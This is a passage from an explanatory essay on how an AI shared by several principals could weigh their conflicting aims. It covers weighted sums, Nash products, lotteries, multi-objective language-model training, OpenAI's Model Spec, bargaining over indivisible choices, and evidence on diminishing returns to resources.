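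Some people who replied rejected the requirement, arguing that an AI that frees a slave leaves the kidnapper worse off, and nobody should count this against the AI. Dai answered that the right test depends on whether the AI is an act of altruism or the result of a bargain. In a bargain, anyone with the power to stop the project has to expect to gain from it. Another reply was that an AI could leave some people worse off so long as nobody could tell in advance who they would be. Dai thought this works only if people couldn't tell even with full knowledge of the design. Otherwise they would study the design and try to shut the project down if they found that they would lose.

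Mennen and Dai want different guarantees. Mennen's axioms prevent the AI from choosing a policy when everyone prefers another. Total victory for the paperclip side meets this condition because the paperclip side likes it best. Dai's requirement depends on how each policy compares with the fallback, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't include a fallback. Mennen's guarantee may be enough for an AI that somebody has already built and controls, but principals who are still deciding whether to share an AI also have to satisfy Dai's.

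### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to draw the weights at random. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI's utility function could depend on a coin flip, and a commenter generalized the idea. The principals agree on the expected utilities they want and hold a draw with suitable odds, and the AI permanently adopts the winning weights. After the draw, the AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Dai accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the principals have to choose the odds themselves and the AI never has a goal that represents what they jointly want. For principals with linear returns who want the same resources, the repair also amounts to a lottery over control. For principals with square-root utility, it is wasteful, since a fair draw between weights of 80–20 and 20–80 is worth 0.61 to each of them, while fixed equal weights are worth 0.71.

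The AI could instead maximize the unweighted sum and break ties by choosing the policy that is best for the worse-off principal. Two principals with linear returns would then get an even split. But the tie-breaking rule applies only to exact ties. If one principal gets 1 percent more utility from each unit than the other does, that principal gets everything. An AI with such a rule also violates continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory, because no gain in equality can make up for even the slightest loss in the total.

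Maximizing the product of the principals' gains, as Nash's rule does, avoids this fragility. With linear returns, fallbacks of 0 and weights of 55 and 45 as exponents, the product is highest at a 55–45 split. This is because maximizing a weighted product is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms, which adds the curvature that the principals' utilities lack. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a more general formula to combine objectives in language-model training. It raises each reward to a power *p* of at most 1, adds up the weighted results and takes the *p*-th root. For principals with linear returns, this gives the shares in the table above with γ equal to 1 − *p*. When *p* is 1, the formula is the plain weighted sum and gives everything to one side. A *p* of 0.9 gives 88–12, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the weighted product.

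The drawback of this curvature is that the AI can be more cautious than any of its principals. In the earlier coin flip, one principal gets 1 and the other gets 0.1, so the product of their utilities is 0.1 whichever way the coin lands. The certain compromise gives each of them 0.5, for a product of 0.25. An AI that maximized the expected product would therefore turn down a gamble that both principals want.

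The rule also does badly, as in Jenny's case, if the AI applies it to one decision at a time. In an example from the discussion of Mennen's post, two people rate three options:

| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. If it looks after the worse-off person or maximizes the product, it picks B in either case, and each person gets 1. If it maximizes the sum, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects 2. The product rule can match this if the AI uses it only once, to choose a policy for both cases before it learns which one it faces. But the AI must then stick to that policy, even when it faces A and B and applying the rule again would lead it to pick B.

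The product also penalizes risk aversion, as Lloyd complained. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a risk-neutral agent divides a pie with a risk-averse agent that has square-root utility. The product gives the risk-averse agent only a third of the pie, though the equal-weight sum would give it just a quarter. A third rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible utility gain, which leaves the risk-averse agent with 38 percent of the pie. The paper argues that the choice between these rules depends on which axioms one accepts, not on better optimization.

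A product has another weakness when there are many principals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with a welfare of 0 makes the whole product 0. If no policy can raise that person's welfare, every policy scores 0, and the rule gives the AI no guidance about the others. The paper therefore keeps the sum, though it acknowledges that a sum rates a world where half the population has 1 and half has 0 as no worse than one where everybody has 0.5.

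Finally, the principals can fix minimum shares and let the AI maximize the sum above them. With linear returns, weights of 55 and 45 and a minimum of 30 units each, the first principal gets 70 and the second gets 30. The side with the lower weight always gets just its minimum, and the weights decide only who gets the rest. If the minimum equals the fallback, each side has a reason to exaggerate its fallback, as Critch warns. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected similarly that such guarantees would make the AI's behaviour too dependent on the status quo. In Dai's example, no fixed division leaves both sides with at least 0.3, so the AI would still need a lottery.

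### Corners in the training of language models

Developers already use weighted sums to train language models on several objectives at once. The objectives are usually qualities such as accuracy and brevity rather than the aims of separate principals, but the training shows how a weighted sum behaves in practice. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives, including the plain weighted sum, with a tenth of their own. In one experiment, they rewarded three small models for solving maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely. In 19 of 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy.

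Accuracy suffered because the other objectives were easier. When Lu and Jiang trained one of the models on accuracy alone, it ended at 54 percent, compared with 36 percent when they trained it on a plain weighted sum of all three objectives. In a test on summaries, the weighted sum cut the average length from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4. The summaries became more faithful to the original articles, but their score for covering the content dropped from 0.241 to 0.054.

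Lu and Jiang show that a small training step improves an objective if the answers with a high total score also tend to score well on that objective. An easy objective can dominate the total, so the model learns little about a harder one. This effect isn't caused by linear returns, and it depends heavily on the model. On one of the three models, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. If the same holds for principals, the one whose aims are hardest for the AI to learn could lose out even with a fair weight.

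Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when the link between its score and the training signal gets too weak. At its strongest setting on the maths problems, accuracy's weight rose to 74 percent of the total and final accuracy rose from 36 to 44 percent, though the answers became somewhat less brief. COVER couldn't prevent the collapse in the summaries. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also adjusts the weights during training, and reports better trade-offs in fewer steps than with fixed weights. When Lu and Jiang tested a method of this kind on a larger model, accuracy still fell from 67 to 51 percent. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that simple weighted sums can neglect some objectives and proposes an alternative, PAMA, which failed to learn in Lu and Jiang's maths experiments.

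*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a counterpart to minimum shares, a training method that replaces the plain sum with a nonlinear formula so that safety never drops below a set threshold.

One common feature of training does protect against corners. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and this penalty curves the frontier. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give an exact formula for a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Suppose there are two answers, each worth 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, and the original model gives them equally often. If *w* is the weight on the first objective and β is the strength of the penalty, the trained model gives the first answer with probability

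1 / (1 + e^(−(2*w* − 1)/β))

With a weight of 0.55 and a β of 0.05, the penalty strength that Jiang and colleagues used to train a language model, the probability is 88 percent. Without a penalty it would be 100 percent, and with a β of 1 it would be about 52 percent. The penalty therefore has the same kind of effect as diminishing returns. Developers normally choose its strength for other reasons, but it partly determines how much the weaker side gets.

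Even with a curved frontier, weights predict results poorly. Jiang and colleagues used evenly spaced weights to train a small model to write summaries that were both good and factually faithful. On the frontier, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest. Their method, which measures the frontier during training and adjusts the weights to match, reduced the ratio to 2.9, though results varied a lot between batches of test prompts. It can also find the weights that lead to a desired position on the frontier. Principals might do better to bargain over that position than over the weights.

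*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found a training process that avoids giving one party everything, without an explicit rule against it. Developers repeatedly retrain models on the models' own outputs, after people with different preferences have selected the ones they like. When the two groups prefer clearly different outputs, each group's favourites end up with a share equal to its weight in the selection, which is what maximizing the weighted product would give. With weights of 55 and 45, 55 percent of the outputs would be the first group's favourites and 45 percent the second's. Each output still pleases only one side, so the principals in effect hold many small lotteries.

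### When the principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals agree on the probabilities. In Dai's second example of a failed merger, they don't. Two AIs find a safe and have one day to decide whether to pay a dollar to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own combination, for an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance of being right. Trying one would then have an expected value of 1.35, less than the value of the dollar, so the merged AI would try neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

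*Servant of Many Masters*, by Critch and Stuart Russell, works out what a shared AI should do instead. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

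No robot with fixed weights can deliver this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives all of it to the same person every time. Critch and Russell prove that for a policy to be Pareto-optimal, or on the utility possibility frontier, the AI has to judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and has to shift the weights as it learns:

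new weight ∝ original weight × probability that the principal gave to what the AI has observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Once the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1, or 90 and 10 percent after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for a split. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

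Over a long period, modest disagreements are enough to shift nearly all the weight to one principal. Suppose the AI makes twenty observations, each of which Alice had thought 60 percent likely and Bob 50 percent likely. Each observation multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.2, so if they started with equal weights, the ratio after twenty is about 38 to 1. With logarithmic utility, Alice would then get 97 percent of whatever the AI divides. She has almost full control ex post, even though both principals agreed to an equal compromise ex ante and both have steeply diminishing returns.

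Bob would have accepted this at the start because he expected to be the better predictor, but he and Alice can't both be right. They expect 27 each from the cake, 54 in total, but no division gives them more than 40 between them. An observer who thinks red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, less than the 20 each would get from a simple split. Critch and Russell add that the arrangement depends on the principals' willingness to uphold the contract after its bets are settled, when the loser knows exactly what it has lost.

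## Which decisions of a shared AI can be divided or mixed

The arguments for compromise all depend on an option between one side's victory and the other's, such as a share of the resources, a midpoint on a scale or a trade between issues. Dai's paperclip and staple makers had no such option, so a coin toss suited them better. Supporters of compromise and supporters of the lottery first disagree about whether a shared AI's real decisions allow a middle option. That depends on the decision, and decisions can usefully be sorted into four kinds.

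| Kind of decision | Examples | What a compromise looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible stock | Computing time, budgets, land, space resources | Each principal gets a share |
| Behaviour that can differ | Tone, language, content for adults | The AI acts differently for each user or region |
| Setting with a workable midpoint | Caution, length of answers | One value between the principals' ideals |
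| Single choice that binds everyone | Releasing a model to the public, allowing an irreversible technology, one rule for all users | Nothing, if the principals look at that choice alone |

Computing time is about the easiest thing to divide. If two ministries share a data centre for 1,000 hours, one can have 600 hours and the other 400. If a job needs every machine at once, the ministries can take turns. Land is harder to divide, since half a plot may be useless without the half that has the well. Space may be easier than land because there is so much of it. Forethought imagines a future in which most people want a fairly ordinary good society, while a smaller group wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it values.

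An AI that talks to millions of people can behave differently with each of them because their conversations are separate. It can swear in one conversation and not in another, and nobody gives anything up unless they care what the AI tells other people.

Some settings must be the same for everyone but can take intermediate values. If a hospital's doctors want its AI to warn them about any drug with at least a 1 percent risk of harm, and its managers prefer a threshold of 10 percent, they could settle on 4 percent. But if half the staff want reports in French and half want them in English, nobody would want reports that switch languages with every sentence. A compromise is workable only if every principal prefers it to the lottery.

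The clearest example of an indivisible choice is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can copy them once they are on the internet, so a developer can't release them to only half the world. If the AI instead runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can open it to some users first, limit what it does for others, or withdraw it. Whether to deploy an AI may therefore be one indivisible choice or many smaller ones, depending on the form of deployment.

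### What one company lets its users change

Published rules for AI systems now in use show how their makers do this sorting. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set them, though it may vary them by product or by a user's age. Below these are instructions from developers (the companies that build products on the model), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override.

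The table shows how the company settles some contested behaviours, with examples from the Model Spec and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

| Behaviour | How OpenAI settles it |
|---|---|
| Swearing | Off by default, but a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to allow it |
| Insulting the user | Off by default, but a user can ask for a "roast" |
| Truthfulness and objectivity | On by default, and only an explicit instruction changes them |
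| Extra safeguards for people under 18 | Depend on age, and users can't switch them off |
| Helping someone make a bomb | Forbidden for everyone |

OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, and keeps root rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. It also uses midpoints, such as the "safe completion", where a model helps with the harmless part of a risky request instead of refusing it or answering it in full. A model acting on a user's behalf has to balance finishing the task quickly against avoiding irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises.

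Adapting the AI to a region is more restricted. OpenAI promises that personalization and localization in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. A government couldn't have ChatGPT give its citizens a more flattering account of an old war as a local setting unless the law required it, though a citizen could ask for such an account.

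When instructions conflict within a conversation, OpenAI ranks them by source, so a developer's instruction overrides a user's. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one wins. Under this rule, whichever member of Critch's couple spoke last to their domestic robot would get their way. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing, which favors any party who prefers inaction. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too heavily to lose business to competitors, but principals who share one AI can't switch to another.

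The Model Spec is better evidence of what an AI can vary than of what rival principals would accept, because one company decides which rules are non-negotiable and everyone else can choose only within those rules.

### A thousand people and one set of defaults

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so the researchers could compare its rankings with the participants'.

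People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. It was lower mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An AI could handle many of these requests differently for different users, but OpenAI used the survey to revise a single set of defaults. It focused on preferences that participants shared, adopted some of the resulting proposals, and deferred or rejected others. It was less likely to change rules with higher authority. OpenAI mentions several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different outlook, as future work, and accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

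One reason for caution was that a permissive rule might help someone manipulate people on a huge scale. Unlike a participant judging one political answer, a company responsible for all its users has reason to consider this risk. So even where an AI can easily behave differently for each user, the principals may insist on one rule because its behavior toward one user can affect other people.

The way the researchers used the rankings also makes compromises hard to find. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the researchers kept those that brought the resulting rankings closer to the participants'. Suppose that 60 percent of people rank three answers as blunt, mixed, cautious, and the other 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. Everybody might think the mixed answer is nearly as good as their favourite. If agreement means the share of pairs that two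 rankings put in the same order, a rule that follows the majority scores 60 percent on average, while a rule that puts the mixed answer first and the blunt one second scores only 53 percent. A search for maximum agreement would choose the majority's ranking, because rankings record the order of people's preferences but not their strength.

The earlier *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) also produced one set of rules. It gathered public preferences through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and turned them into a "constitution", a list of written principles. The researchers then trained a language model on these principles using Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic. Members of the public who disliked the result had no version of their own.

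Other projects test whether models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a similar test for OpenAI's rules alone. These tests matter for any compromise that depends on the AI behaving as agreed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

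None of these projects measures how often an AI's decisions fall into each of the four kinds, and no such count is well known. Counting the rules that users can override would be a poor substitute, because one rule may apply to millions of conversations and another to almost none. A count of decisions would also need to account for their stakes, because a single decision to publish a dangerous model's weights could matter more than all of the model's choices of tone.

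### Trading one issue for another

Principals can often reach a compromise by combining decisions that allow no compromise separately, as Jenny did with her two moral theories. Suppose two countries share an AI and disagree about two yes-or-no questions: whether it should keep permanent records of its conversations, and whether it may help design weapons. The first country values getting its way on records at 8 and on weapons at 2, and the second country's values are the reverse.

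| How they decide | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| One coin flip for control of both questions | 5 | 5 |
| A separate coin flip for each question | 5 | 5 |
| First country decides on records, second on weapons | 8 | 8 |

Neither question has a middle answer, but the trade gives each country 80 percent of what complete control would give it. If records were the only question, the countries would have nothing to trade, and the only options would again be a coin flip or one side's victory.

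Both countries prefer this trade to a draw for control of both questions if the first country's chance of winning the draw is between 20 and 80 percent. At 90 percent, the draw is worth 9 to the first country and 1 to the second, so the first would refuse the trade. They could still agree that the first country decides on records and that they hold a draw only for weapons, which the first country has a 75 percent chance of winning. This is worth 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 9.5 to the first country and 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the second.

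As with the planets and stars, both countries gain because they care about different things. If both valued records at 8 and weapons at 2, the country that decided only the weapons question would get 2. It would prefer the coin flip, which gives it 5 on average.

Countries with the same priorities can still gain from dividing the questions if a second win adds less value than the first, just as they can with a divisible stock. Suppose winning both questions is worth 10 to each country and winning either one alone is worth 7. If each country takes one question, both get 7, compared with the 5 they would expect from a single coin flip for both questions. But if the questions depend on each other, so that winning one alone is worth only 3, the coin flip is better.

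Trades like this need a long enough list of questions and some idea of how much each principal cares about each one. OpenAI's survey collected little of this information because participants judged each behaviour in isolation. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, noting that people rated erotic content without weighing it against children's safety or emotional reliance. If two people want opposite rules on both erotica and political persuasion, their separate rankings don't show which issue each would concede.

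People sometimes find these trades by themselves. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering. Advanced AI might make such deals much easier to find, since each party could have AI delegates with plenty of time to look for them. It could also make contracts harder to break, which matters when one party gets its half of a trade before the other. If the AI starts keeping records today and the question of weapons comes up in five years, the first country will already have what it wanted when its turn comes to concede.

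### Paying for a yes or a no

If the principals have only one question to settle, they can use money as a second issue to trade. Suppose that one principal would pay up to $100 million to have a system deployed and the other would pay up to $60 million to stop it. If both value money in proportion to its amount, a fair coin flip is worth $50 million to the first and $30 million to the second. If they instead deploy the system and the first pays the second $40 million, the outcome is worth $60 million to the first and $40 million to the second. Any payment between $30 million and $50 million makes both better off than the coin flip.

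If stopping the system were also worth $100 million to the second principal, the only payment both would accept would be $50 million, and neither would gain from it. Both would gain if they were risk-averse about money, because the payment removes the gamble.

States have made payments like this. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley also looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the attempt failed and the war followed.

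A payment can also protect a minority. Forethought expects that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it cheaply, the few who care could pay for large improvements. But a principal with strong feelings and nothing to offer gets nothing from a market, while an equal lottery would at least give it a chance of getting what it wants.

Some owners won't sell, either. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. The collector could buy most of them, because most owners would rather have the money, but museums keep some and a few private owners are too attached to theirs to sell. Public bodies have stricter limits. A drug regulator that shares an AI with the companies it oversees can't accept their money in return for weaker safety checks. A group that decides by majority vote may also ban something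 that the majority mildly dislikes and a minority values highly, without finding out what the minority would have offered to keep it.

The largest payments people imagine in an AI-rich future are in resources that nobody owns yet. In another example from Forethought, Beth will pay Bill if private owners receive space resources by 2060, and Bill will pay Beth if they don't. They can make this bet only because the outcome is undecided. Until it is settled, a title to a star or a permit for a fraction of the Sun's energy is a weak offer to a rival in exchange for control of an AI.

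Promises of future income have a similar problem. Forethought points out that escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. It is also unclear whether courts would enforce a contract over a future windfall, and no court can reliably enforce one between great powers. Principals who need to compensate another party today are therefore better off using computing time, cash or concessions on other questions, which they can hand over at once.

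### Thrones, territory and the date of an irreversible choice

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether anything that states fight over is truly indivisible. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. He argues that most disputes have several dimensions, that states can pay each other or link one issue to another, and that if only two outcomes are possible, they can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided costly internal wars.

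The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate, with one ruling for three years and then the other for one. Time on the throne could have been divided this way, but an alternating king would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended the arrangement at home. Fearon concludes that when leaders can't find a middle option, the cause is usually domestic politics and similar pressures, not the thing they are fighting over.

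Taking turns works for a shared AI whenever the principals can reverse the decision. The AI can follow one country's rule on weapons research this year and another's the next, although anything it designs in the first year will still exist in the second. Taking turns doesn't work for releasing a technology that nobody can withdraw, such as an engineered gene that spreads through wild populations by itself, but the principals can still bargain over when to release it.

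Suppose one principal wants such a technology now and the other never wants it, and they agree to allow it in 20 years. Each values getting its way forever at 1 and gives every year the same weight, apart from discounting later years. If the supporter discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the compromise is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 to it. If the opponent discounts by 5 percent, most of what it cares about falls within the first 20 years, so the compromise is worth 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 to it. Both prefer this to a fair coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the discount rates are swapped, the same delay is worth only 0.36 to the supporter and 0.18 to the opponent, so they should flip the coin.

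Sometimes no date, payment or trade can provide a compromise. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even then the sides don't need to fight. Suppose two states want an indivisible territory, the first would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value.

value of war: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

value of a draw with the same odds: 0.6 and 0.4

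Both states do better with the draw than with war, whatever the odds and however much either side likes risk, because the draw gives them the same chances without the costs of fighting. Powell compares it to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same as in court. The obstacle is commitment, since arbitration is pointless if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. So Powell treats indivisibility as a form of the commitment problem and not as a separate cause of war.

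This argument supports a lottery over war but leaves open whether a compromise would be better than either. Principals facing a truly indivisible choice can still agree to a lottery. They may find it easier than states do to commit to the result, because the AI can carry out the draw itself, as in Critch's procedure. To escape the result, the loser would have to alter or replace the AI, which is harder than breaking a promise unless the loser owns the computers it runs on.

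A fair draw is harder to uphold when it decides whether to allow an irreversible technology. A draw that allows the technology settles the matter, but after a draw that forbids it, the losing side can ask for another. If it gets a new draw every ten years, the chance that the ban is still in force after three fair draws is only 12.5 percent. The opponents would therefore need a promise that the first result is final, or odds much better than one half.

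Other political scientists have studied how a place comes to seem indivisible. In *Uncommon Ground*, Goddard (2006) attributes this to how the parties justify their claims. Leaders choose justifications to win support, but some of these then prevent them from recognizing the other side's claim as legitimate. Goddard applies this to Ulster, arguing that the struggle over Irish self-rule made it indivisible and that this outcome was never inevitable.

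Time can have a similar effect. Hassner's *The Path to Intractability* argues that as a territorial dispute ages, the parties increasingly see the land as a single whole with sharp boundaries and find it harder to think of a substitute. Hassner has also studied holy places such as Jerusalem and Ayodhya, which believers often regard as impossible to share. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is more optimistic, based on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion. Powell replies to such work that states may bargain harder over some places than others, but a lottery would still be better for both sides than fighting. He is right about expected utility, but a leader who has called a territory sacred may find a coin toss for it as hard to defend at home as an alternating king.

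Disputes over a shared AI could harden in the same ways. Two governments that disagree about how cautious the AI should be can bargain over intermediate levels of caution. But if one has told its public that any restriction is censorship, and the other that any relaxation is a betrayal of children, they have turned the dispute into an all-or-nothing choice. More hopefully, OpenAI reports that its staff, when writing the Model Spec, could often reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Rival states would have a harder time than colleagues with one employer. Still, principals can at least list the separate questions and the intermediate options before any of them has promised its supporters that none exist.

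## Whether principals have diminishing returns to resources

Once principals have found something to divide, the case for dividing it depends on how much each values a part compared with the whole. Economists have estimated this many times for individuals, though only for ordinary amounts of money. Evidence about states, companies and political movements is mostly indirect. Researchers have also begun to measure the attitudes of AI systems, which may one day be parties to such deals.

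### What people's choices about money reveal

The usual measure of how fast returns diminish is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the γ in the earlier formula. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combined 1,021 estimates of it from 92 studies.

These studies infer people's attitudes to risk from how much they consume and what their investments earn. If risky investments pay far more than safe ones and people still don't buy more of them, they must strongly dislike risk. Elminejad and colleagues left out studies that couldn't separate a dislike of risk from a dislike of year-to-year changes in spending.

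An earlier version of the analysis, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), gives the average published estimate of risk aversion as 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Both are far too high, because researchers and journals tend to discard results that are statistically weak or have the wrong sign. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Studies of shareholders find substantially lower values.

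The table applies these values to two gambles with even odds. One leaves a person with 50 or 150 units. The other is the race in Moorhouse's example, which leaves each country with 1 or 10,000 units.

| γ | Sure amount as good as 50 or 150 | Sure amount as good as 1 or 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100 | 5,000.5 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 93 | 2,550 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 87 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 2.0 |
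| 7 | 56 | 1.1 |

If γ is 1 or more, a guaranteed half of the 10,000 units is at least fifty times the minimum a party would accept to give up the race. But this assumes that the utility curve keeps its shape while resources grow ten-thousandfold. The estimates can't support that, because consumption per person in a rich country rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year.

Suppose Maya and Leo both have logarithmic utility up to $1 million. Above that, Maya's utility stays logarithmic, while Leo values every further dollar as much as the millionth. They make the same choices about any gamble on sums below $1 million, so nobody could tell them apart by studying such choices. Now each gets even odds of ending up with $1 trillion or $10,000. Maya would give up this gamble for anything over $100 million, but Leo would want almost $500 billion.

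### How much money people say they want

Surveys can at least cover larger sums. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. Participants chose from prizes in an imaginary lottery, ranging from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. The odds of winning were the same for every prize, so choosing a smaller one did not improve them.

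In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8 to 39 percent. A later account by the researchers, CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, reports that less than a quarter of all respondents chose $100 billion.

Someone who wants no more than $10 million should prefer to have it for certain rather than gamble on any larger sum. Giving that much to all 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's household wealth today. That is impossible now but would be possible after the thousandfold growth that Drexler considers.

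The answers are hypothetical, though, and cover only the money people want for their own lives. They also don't show how fast returns diminish for those who chose the top prize. Maya would choose it too, because logarithmic utility never stops rising. Economists who responded to the survey cited older research by Richard Easterlin and colleagues as proof that human wants are insatiable. In a follow-up, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno argue that this research used highly selective parts of its data.

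A larger problem is that the people who control a powerful AI won't be a random sample. Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. People who value power and success are probably more likely than average to run a government or an AI company.

### Moral views with and without a ceiling

Principals may also want an AI to serve their moral views. A view is *bounded above* if it sets a ceiling on how good the world could be, however many resources go into improving it. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing civilisation on Earth and a few nearby planets may hold such a view. An *unbounded* view sets no such ceiling. For example, a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, may think that twice as many galaxies could hold twice as many happy lives and so be worth twice as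 much.

If a view is bounded and there is enough to share, a guaranteed share is better than the lottery. Suppose that having nothing is worth 0 and that the value approaches a ceiling of 1 as resources grow. A 10 percent chance of controlling a stock *R* is then worth at most 0.1, while a guaranteed tenth of the stock is worth *u*(*R*/10), which approaches 1 as *R* grows. The guaranteed tenth is therefore better once *R* is large enough, even if the view has increasing returns or a threshold at first.

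How large the stock of resources must be before returns diminish noticeably depends on where the value a view assigns to resources levels off. If it levels off only at around ten thousand galaxies, returns may still be almost linear for principals who are dividing one galaxy. A view can also be unbounded and still have steeply diminishing returns, as when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

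In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are highly uncertain which kind of view is correct. They point out that a tiny fraction of all resources might be enough to create a nearly ideal future by the standards of views that are easy to satisfy, and they recommend devoting that fraction to those views.

### What great wealth does to preferences

The same people can have steeply diminishing returns now and nearly linear returns once they are much richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain this by the order in which people satisfy their wants. Food, housing and comfort come first, and each further dollar spent on them soon adds little. As people get richer, they spend more of each extra dollar on whichever want is slowest to satisfy, and with enough wealth they spend nearly all of it there.

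Leo could have become the person in the earlier example in just this way. Suppose that he spends *x* dollars on himself and *y* dollars on a cause, and that his utility is

ln(*x*) + *y* / 1,000,000

When he already spends *x* dollars on himself, another dollar spent that way adds 1/*x* to his utility, while a dollar given to the cause always adds a millionth. If he has $50,000, a dollar spent on himself is worth twenty times as much to him as one given to the cause, so he gives nothing. Past $1 million, he gives every extra dollar to the cause. His utility is therefore logarithmic up to $1 million and a straight line above that.

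If two people like Leo share an AI but support different causes, there is still a case for compromise, but it is very weak. Suppose the winner of a fair draw ends up with $1 trillion and the loser with $10,000. Each would prefer a guaranteed half, but its advantage over the draw is equivalent to only about $1.8 million, and would be no larger if they were sharing a thousand trillion dollars. If dividing control wasted even a thousandth of the total, both would prefer the draw. They could also get the whole benefit of an even split by guaranteeing each person $1 million and drawing lots for the rest, so diminishing returns justify little more than a guaranteed minimum for principals like these.

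The date of the bargain therefore matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with preferences like Leo's might get most of what they want from a bargain made today, because they soon have enough of the goods they value most. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants are linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

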